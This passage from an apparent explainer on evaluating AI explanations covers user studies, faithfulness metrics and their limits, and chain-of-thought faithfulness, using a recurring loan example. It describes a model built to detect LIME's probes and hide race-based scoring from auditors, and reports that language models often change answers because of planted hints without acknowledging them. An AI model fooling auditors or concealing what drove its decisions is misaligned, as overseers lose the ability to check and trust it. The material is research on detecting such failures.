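| LIME | Weights for five features | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that makes the output very likely | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | The most similar stored case | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | Steps to an altered input with the opposite output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the data by type of test, prototypes also significantly improved counterfactual predictions, by 9.5 points. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance would produce about one. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the other methods may also have helped somewhat. The experiment is stronger evidence that we can't assume explanations work than that any particular method does.

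In one of the failures, the network rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. Participants then had to predict the rating after several words were changed, including "bittersweet", which became "teary". Anchor's rule didn't help them because it covered only reviews that contained "bittersweet", and a sufficient condition for an output doesn't show what the network will do when that condition isn't met.

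People can also predict a model's outputs without understanding why it produces them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people learn to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts, using highlights meant to show which part of each chart mattered to the classification. Even when the highlights were completely correct, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A tester can catch this by also asking people to state the rule, or by including test items for which the right rule and a likely wrong one give different predictions. For instance, anyone who wrongly thinks the lender refuses people under 30 would predict a refusal for a 25-year-old with no debts and a high income.

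Some of Hase and Bansal's students said that by the time of the test they found it hard to remember what they had learned, so a low score may partly reflect poor memory rather than poor understanding. Researchers have since adapted simulation tests to language models, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

### Asking people whether they understand

Questionnaires are much quicker. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which defines satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. In the version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), people rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. One statement is "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works". Others concern whether the explanations are detailed, complete and useful, and whether they help people judge when to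 trust the model.

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, adapted a common usability questionnaire into the System Causability Scale, particularly for medicine. *APOLLO* (2024), which used the scale to test warnings about phishing emails, lists its statements, including "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality" and "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations". The scale gives a score between 0 and 1, and *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as average.

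These scales can show that a letter is confusing or too short. But an applicant who believed the false letter about a short credit history could agree with nearly every statement on either scale.

Ratings are also a poor guide to performance. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the system's reasons, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. The composite explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions. Baer and colleagues deliberately made some of their highlights inaccurate. They found that people's ratings tracked their ability to predict the AI only when the highlights were fully correct, so ratings may not be a reliable way to find bad explanations.

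### Do simpler models help?

The usual measure that doesn't require human participants is model size, such as the number of inputs, rules or weights. Size is objective and easy to measure, but it can't rank models of different kinds. For example, Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes. Software can also replace the participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes algorithms that learn to do the participants' task from the explanations. The algorithms did relatively well with explanations that helped people and worse with ones that didn't, so they could be an inexpensive way to discard bad explanations before a study with people.

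Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether small, readable models help people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model much like the loan formula. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. All four versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

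People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its estimates no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though the two-feature model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than they did.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also deliberately tested people on an apartment that the model greatly overpriced. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, and a second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. The researchers suspect information overload. A loan officer who is busy multiplying debt ratios by 6 might likewise fail to notice that an applicant with no years in a job has retired.

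This complicates Rudin's case for readable models but doesn't refute it. The participants were lay people who each had a few minutes, and a developer with a week to study the bathroom weight would probably see the problem. The experiment does show that predicting a model's output and catching its mistakes are separate skills, so a lender that wants people to do both has to test each one separately.

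### Doing the real task

A loan officer's job is to make good lending decisions, and predicting the formula's output can at most help with that. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared predicting an AI's decisions with making one's own. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above some percentage, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. One group of 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. Another group of 102 made their own decisions, most of them with the AI's advice.

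| | Predicting the AI | Deciding for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Photographs (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Photographs (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with photographs | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A developer using only the prediction test would have concluded that people liked the photographs and that the two explanations worked equally well. But the decision-makers preferred the ingredients, so a developer who relied on their preference would have chosen the explanation that left people much worse at noticing the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

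The researchers think effort explains the difference. People can't predict an AI's decision without studying the explanation, but they can make their own decision about a plate of food without looking at the explanation. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and most preferred the photographs, as in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention to them.

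Explanations improved decisions here. People were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with unexplained advice from the AI and 74% with explained advice, but the AI would have been right 75% of the time by itself. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern throughout earlier research, where explanations seemed to help people but the AI was more accurate without them. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI alone 87% and the two together 75%.

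Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which the AI was about as good as they were: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering law-school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when the AI showed only its recommendation and its confidence. Highlighting the words behind the recommendation didn't improve the score (88%). Explanations gave no significant benefit on the other two tasks either, even when a person wrote them.

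Speed is another common measure of performance, but it is hard to interpret because a loan officer could work fastest by clicking "accept" every time, without understanding the explanation.

### Persuasion and understanding

Bansal and colleagues also separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the law-school questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. People became more likely to agree with the AI either way. Over-reliance means accepting advice one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice one should have accepted.

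Average accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose a loan officer gets advice that is right 80% of the time. With only two possible decisions, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer, so

accuracy = 0.8 × share of right advice accepted + 0.2 × share of wrong advice rejected

Here are three invented versions of the officer's behaviour.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
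|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Informative explanation | 95% | 30% | 90% |

The persuasive explanation improves accuracy by 2 points, but the officer now catches only a fifth of the errors instead of half, and does no better than someone who accepts everything. If a study reported only the accuracy gain, the explanation would look like a success. When an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount, accuracy goes up as long as the advice is right more than half the time. So with a good enough AI, any explanation that makes people more compliant will look helpful, whether or not anyone understands it.

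An explanation that helps people judge the advice should instead widen the gap between the two acceptance rates. Either rate alone can mislead. In the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, for example, gendered words made people overrule the AI more often but no more accurately.

Even the gap doesn't measure understanding alone. An officer could understand the loan formula perfectly and still be no better than the formula at predicting who will repay. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes this point by re-analyzing two earlier experiments. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions when the task was detecting deceptive text, but barely helped when it was classifying the sentiment of text. The second result was unsurprising because those explanations could add little to the information people already had. A lender that finds no improvement in its officers' decisions should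 therefore also run a simulation test, to learn whether the officers misunderstood the explanations or understood them but didn't find them useful.

### What the combined experiments show

Meta-analyses pool many experiments by converting each result into an effect size, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (an effect size of 0.23). Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

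The result depended more on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both. In one experiment, people scored 81% at classifying birds and the AI scored 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the AI did better, adding people lowered its score. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73% and people scored 55%, and together they got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice about it.

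*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers' newest analysis, covers generative AI, and AI agents did most of the work of finding and reading the studies. It pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers and found a similar pattern, with people using AI doing 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. But this compares different experiments that also differed in their tasks and AI systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test. Generative AI's explanations may also be more useful than highlighted words, since a paragraph about a diagnosis can teach a doctor something about the disease.

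*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) directly tests what explanations add to an AI's advice. Across 27 articles on classification tasks, people given explained advice outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people given unexplained advice by only 0.09. If scores are normally distributed, the smaller effect means that a random person given explained advice would outscore a random person given unexplained advice about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

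Even that may be an overestimate, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between them were not significant.

Haag's result is the best estimate of how much explanations help people classify things with an AI's advice, and it shows very little benefit on average. It is less informative about refused applicants, who don't have to decide whether to accept the lender's advice. A counterfactual that doesn't improve a loan officer's accuracy might still help an applicant. The year-long comparison of refusal letters would test this, or failing that, a counterfactual simulation test on people who have applied for loans.

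### Helping people catch errors

Several designs seem to reduce over-reliance. One has people decide before they see the AI's advice, which forces them to think about the case. In their third apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price every apartment before telling them there would be a model. Those who then saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which this approach led to more accurate decisions than any other tested, but they also note that such techniques don't always work.

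Pointing out unusual cases can also help. In the fourth apartment experiment, the harm from showing the model's weights essentially disappeared among participants who saw a note saying that an apartment had a peculiar combination of features. This evidence is stronger than the third experiment's because the people with and without the note took part in the same experiment.

Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation with the AI's confidence. People always saw an explanation of the AI's recommendation, but they saw the case for the alternative only when the AI's confidence was low. They agreed with the AI less when its confidence was low, as intended, but their decisions didn't become significantly more accurate. People who doubt a recommendation still need to be able to work out the right answer themselves.

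A lender could combine the first two designs cheaply. Its officers would record their own decisions before seeing the score, and the system would flag unusual applicants, such as anyone with no years in a job. To test this, the lender could include some past applications that the formula had got wrong and count how many the officers caught.

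## How can we measure whether an explanation is accurate?

The letter about a short credit history is easy to prove false because anyone can check which inputs the loan formula uses. With a large neural network, we usually don't know the true explanation, so we can't compare a letter with it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if we knew what was important to a model, we wouldn't need to estimate it.

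Researchers test an explanation by changing the input, the weights or the training data and checking whether the model behaves as the explanation implies it should. Most of these tests are for feature attributions.

### Agreement with the model

Methods such as LIME imitate the model with a simpler one, and the easiest test of their accuracy is fidelity, or how often the two models give the same answer.

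Good agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same inputs, as with the rule about refusing applicants under 30. Phillips and colleagues also describe a way to cheat, which Slack and colleagues demonstrated. A dishonest lender could build a model that detects LIME's artificial variations on an application and scores them with a harmless formula, but scores real applicants by race. LIME would then accurately describe the harmless formula. An auditor would be more likely to notice if they measured agreement on real applications.

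### Removing the important inputs

If an explanation correctly identifies the pixels that led a network to label an image a dog, removing those pixels should lower its confidence in that label. In the deletion test, software removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and plots the network's confidence as it goes. A smaller area under the curve is better because it means confidence fell early. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. *RISE* (2018) set out both tests, and its deletion test turns the removed pixels black.

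A loan application has no equivalent of a black pixel in an image, so removing an input means replacing it with some baseline value. Suppose two explanations of the original refusal agree that the debt ratio mattered most but disagree about what came second. This table shows the score after replacing each input in turn, first with the average applicant's value and then with the value for the borderline applicant from the first worked example.

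| Baseline | Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | Debt, years, income | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Average applicant | Debt, income, years | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Borderline applicant | Debt, years, income | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Borderline applicant | Debt, income, years | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The better explanation is the one that moves the score away from a refusal faster. The first explanation is better if the baseline is the average applicant, and the second is better if the baseline is the borderline applicant. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows the same problem in image tests, where the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels.

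Removal also creates inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with a network that correctly labelled 76.68% of a standard set of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like them.

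ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests an explanation method by replacing the pixels it ranks highest in every training and test image, training five new networks from scratch, and measuring their accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the method. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, including plain derivatives and integrated gradients, which adds up the derivatives along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Only methods that combined many noisy estimates in particular ways clearly did better than random selection.

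ROAR has its own weakness, because the retrained model isn't the one that needed explaining. Suppose a lender's model relies on years in the job, and applicants' ages carry nearly the same information. If the lender removes years in the job and retrains, the new model can use age and predict about as well as before. Under ROAR, years in the job would then seem not to have mattered to the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are gone, so they test several levels of removal.

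*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) raises a more serious criticism. The researchers blurred saliency maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the network because it uses only the map, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The likely reason is that blurred maps remove pixels in clumps. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% after a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither choice of pixels was based on what the original network relied on. A good ROAR score can therefore come from the shape of the removed area.

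Deletion and insertion scores can be misleading too. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models* (2025) reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong kind of saliency map, can outscore leading methods. Developers can also optimise a method for these tests, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does with the insertion and deletion curves. Such a method will score well, so its developers need other evidence that it is accurate.

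### Predicting the effect of a change

An attribution can also serve as a prediction. If a lender says that each year in the job is worth 0.2 points, taking away one year should lower the score by 0.2. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how wrong such predictions are:

infidelity = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here x is the input, f is the model, I is the change to the input and Φ is the attribution. I·Φ is the change in output that the attribution predicts, f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change, and E is the average over all the changes tested. A lower score means the attribution is more accurate.

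In this formula, Φ is an amount per unit of input, so we divide each SHAP attribution in the first worked example by the applicant's difference from the average for that input. For income, −0.4 ÷ −10 = 0.04, which is the true weight. The other two attributions also give the true weights, −6 and 0.2.

The true weights have an infidelity of 0 because they predict every change exactly. An explanation that omits years in the job has weights of 0.04, −6 and 0. If the test changes only years in the job, by one year, this explanation predicts no change but the score moves by 0.2, so the infidelity is 0.2² = 0.04. If the test changes it by five years, the infidelity is 1. If the test changes only income and debts, the infidelity is 0, so the test does not detect the omission. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the tester reports which changes they made.

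Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods each give the best possible explanation for some choice of changes to the inputs. Derivatives are best when the test makes tiny changes to one input. Leaving out one input at a time is best when the test also removes inputs one at a time, and Shapley values are best when the test uses a particular mixture of removing single inputs and groups of inputs.

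Sound methods can disagree about the same model. For example, the model f = a × b outputs 1 when both inputs equal 1. Replacing either input with its baseline of 0 reduces the output to 0, so the leave-one-out method gives each input a credit of 1. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two possible orders of adding the inputs. The first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each gets an average credit of 1/2.

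| Change | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by leave-one-out | Fall predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Remove b | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Remove both | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Leave-one-out gives the correct effect only for removing one input, and Shapley values only for removing both. If a tester weighted the three possible removals equally, infidelity would be lowest with a credit of two thirds for each input, which neither method gives.

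Another measure from Yeh and colleagues concerns stability. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all y within r of x

A low value is reassuring, but a lender that blamed every refusal on a short credit history would get a perfect score of 0, whatever its real reasons were. An accurate explanation may also have to change abruptly. For example, applicants with debt ratios of 0.34 and 0.36 may need different explanations because the extra penalty starts at 0.35. Yeh and colleagues therefore use sensitivity together with infidelity. They found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs usually improved both.

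### Randomised models and known answers

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise them. This network learns nothing general about what the images show, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

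Plain derivatives and Grad-CAM, which works from a late layer of the network, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives along the way, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network was random, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

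*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of such a check depend on the task, so failing one may not mean that a method is inaccurate. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Passing doesn't prove that a method is accurate either. A program that turned a network's weights into meaningless coloured noise would pass, because different weights would produce different noise.

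The images with several objects are an example of a synthetic task, where researchers know the right answer because they set up the problem. Hooker and colleagues used a synthetic task to test ROAR. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and ranked the 12 useless inputs as the most important. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held up until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

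A lender could do something similar by inventing applicants, scoring them with the loan formula and training a neural network to reproduce the scores. A good attribution method should then recover weights close to 0.04, −6 and 0.2. The lender would have to vary the three inputs independently, or the network might learn a different rule that gives the same scores.

*XAI-Units* (2025) benchmarks attribution methods with unit tests, named after the checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code. These tests are good at exposing bad methods, but a method that recovers three weights in a simple model may still fail on a network that has learned something much more complicated. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) notes that image explanations rarely have known correct answers outside synthetic settings.

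### The disagreement problem

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

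Almost none of the interviewees compared the attribution numbers themselves, since different methods use different scales. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

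feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| ÷ k

Two correct explanations can have low feature agreement. The refused applicant's two largest attributions are for debts and years in the job if the baseline is the average applicant, and for debts and income if it is the borderline applicant. Only debts appears in both pairs, so feature agreement with k = 2 is one half.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked large regions almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), but the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and a smoothed version of plain derivatives were essentially uncorrelated (0.001).

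Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the tabular data, plain derivatives consistently agreed with their smoothed version, and integrated gradients agreed with derivatives multiplied by the input. It is unsurprising that the two pairs disagreed with each other, because the first measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They often based their choice on a method's theory or publication date, on whether its explanation matched their intuition, or on a belief that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data. Relying on intuition is risky because it favors coherent explanations whether or not they are correct.

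Fourteen of the participants had met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity. Krishna and colleagues' headline finding, that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, therefore refers to 12 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This could spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

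### An impossibility theorem

Better attribution methods of the usual kind can't settle every disagreement. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if an input that doesn't interact with the others gets the same attribution as it would alone.

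Suppose a refused applicant with an income of 50 wants to know whether earning slightly more would help, and the baseline income is 60. In one model, the score rises by a point between incomes of 50 and 55 and returns to its original level at 60, while in another it falls by a point and then recovers. Both models give the same score at 50 and 60, so completeness forces the attribution for income to be zero in each. A raise to 52 would help under the first model and hurt under the second, but the applicant can't tell from the attribution which model was used. Adding debts and years in the job to the models wouldn't change this, because linearity keeps the attribution for income at zero as long as income doesn't interact with them.

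The theorem generalises this. Someone uses an attribution to decide whether a model has some behaviour near an input, such as rising with income. Sensitivity here is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it isn't, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing does equally well. A coin toss gives 50% for both, and always answering "yes" gives 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

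The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the case being explained, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range being asked about. The second is that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with different straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet the second.

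Attributions might still work better on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain derivatives and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

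This doesn't make SHAP's numbers false, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions of what would happen if an input changed a little. That reading is safe for a linear model such as the loan formula. Derivatives also reliably predict the effect of sufficiently small changes. A lender could also restrict its network so that a higher income never lowers the score, which would rule out the second model in the example.

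The most general alternative is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, the output can't change faster than the inputs do, and someone wants to know whether changing ten inputs by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect this over 90% of the time without false alarms. For a single input, their formula gives about five runs. Asking a specific question about one input can therefore take less computation and be more reliable than calculating a full set of attributions.

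### Do the metrics agree?

Different accuracy metrics can rank the same explanation methods differently. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, compared such rankings. One metric correlated moderately with others, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two had no correlation with any of the rest and were also unreliable at telling methods apart.

Inconsistent testing is part of the problem. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports that researchers use different baselines and datasets, which makes it impossible to compare methods across papers. Shared software helps, and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes one toolkit, Quantus, that offers more than 30 metrics, though this also gives developers more chances to pick a flattering one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree.

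Standardised software can't remove every disagreement, because the metrics test different claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that infidelity and two common tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how much removing the selected inputs lowers the output, and sufficiency measures how much keeping only those inputs lowers it. For a × b, an explanation that names only a gets the best possible comprehensiveness score, because removing a reduces the output to zero. It gets the worst possible sufficiency score, because a is necessary but not sufficient, and keeping only a also reduces the output to zero.

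Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurate" is an incomplete requirement until someone states what the explanation claims. They apply this to a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for loan refusal letters, which gives as reasons the factors with the largest Shapley shares. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score only when they occur together.

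| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the record of credit use were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't always better. If the risk score rises when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one doesn't lower the score, so neither factor would count in that ranking.

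A lender should therefore decide what its letter means before choosing a metric. If the letter means "Correcting this would help you most", the lender needs to run the model with each factor corrected. If it means "This accounts for the largest share of the gap between you and an approved applicant", the lender needs Shapley values and a suitable approved applicant for comparison. Shanklin and colleagues favour choosing an applicant near the approval threshold, because the refused applicant wants to know where they fell short of qualifying.

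Even a well-chosen accuracy metric doesn't predict whether an explanation will help anyone. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared three such metrics, including deletion and insertion, with how much image explanations helped people in practice, and found all three to be poor predictors. Developers still need the tests with people described in the previous section.

### Testing explanations of a network's internals

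The tests described so far mostly examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to describe the computations inside a network, such as which group of units handles which part of a task. They might claim, for example, that one unit in a lender's neural network represents the debt ratio.

A common first test is to train a small model, called a probe, to predict the debt ratio from the unit's activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about the debt ratio, but the network may not use that information to produce its output.

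To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to interfere with the network's internal activity. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies part of its activity from one run into the other. Suppose the network has learned to reproduce the loan formula. The researcher runs it on the refused applicant, whose debt ratio is 0.4, and on an otherwise identical applicant with a ratio of 0.3. Copying the unit's activity from the second run into the first should raise the score from 0.0 to 0.6. If the score rises only to 0.2, the unit probably carries part of the effect and other parts of the network carry the rest.

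Researchers can also switch off a unit, or switch off everything except the units thought to produce the output. These tests are internal versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and they can disagree for the same reason. If two units each encode the debt ratio and either is enough, switching off one doesn't change the output, even though the network was using it.

Interference can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce, much as removing 90% of a photograph's pixels creates an unrealistic image. Copying activity from another real run usually disrupts the network less than setting it to zero, but the combination may still be unnatural. If a patched network behaves oddly, the researcher has to work out whether the explanation was wrong or the patch broke something else.

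## Do language models explain themselves accurately?

If the lender used a language model to decide on loans, a refused applicant could ask it why and get a fluent reply. That would satisfy NIST's first principle, which requires only that an explanation exists. But the reply could be false, and readers tend to trust such text. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make models interpretable, as did 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

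The lender could take the explanation from the chain of thought, which the model writes before it decides, or from its answer to "Why did you refuse?", which it writes afterwards. A language model produces text piece by piece, using everything written so far as input for the next piece. The chain of thought can therefore influence the decision, although it doesn't have to. The later answer can't, and the model could produce it from the application, the decision and what it has learned about how people usually justify refusals. In ISO/IEC's terms, that answer could easily be a justification and not a rationale.

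### Planting a hint

The most common test of a chain of thought starts with a multiple-choice question. Researchers record the model's answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch, and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it:

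faithfulness rate = switches where the text acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

The lender could run this test by adding the note "The branch manager expects us to refuse this one" to an application that the model approved. If the model now refuses the application and its chain of thought discusses only the debt ratio, the chain of thought has left out the note that changed the decision.

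Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they biased the prompts, for instance with worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. The biases changed models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training led models to exploit hints more, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

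Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and more explicit versions of the six hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged them in 69.7% of those. The table shows some of the rates.

| Model | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Young, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | – | 90% |
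| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 68% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 56% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | – | 40% |

Larger models weren't reliably better at acknowledging the hints that influenced them, and the kind of hint mattered more than model size. Models acknowledged 79% of the influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 54% of those attributed to a professor and 36% of those presented as the model's own previous answer. The lender's note from the branch manager is most like the professor's opinion.

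Anthropic reported that this test had stopped working on some of its later models because they hardly used hints any more. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. An automated research system at Redwood Research, following a person's experimental design, tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. All of them still followed hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most but rarely acknowledged them. However, users see only a summary of the newest commercial models' reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned hints that the summary left out.

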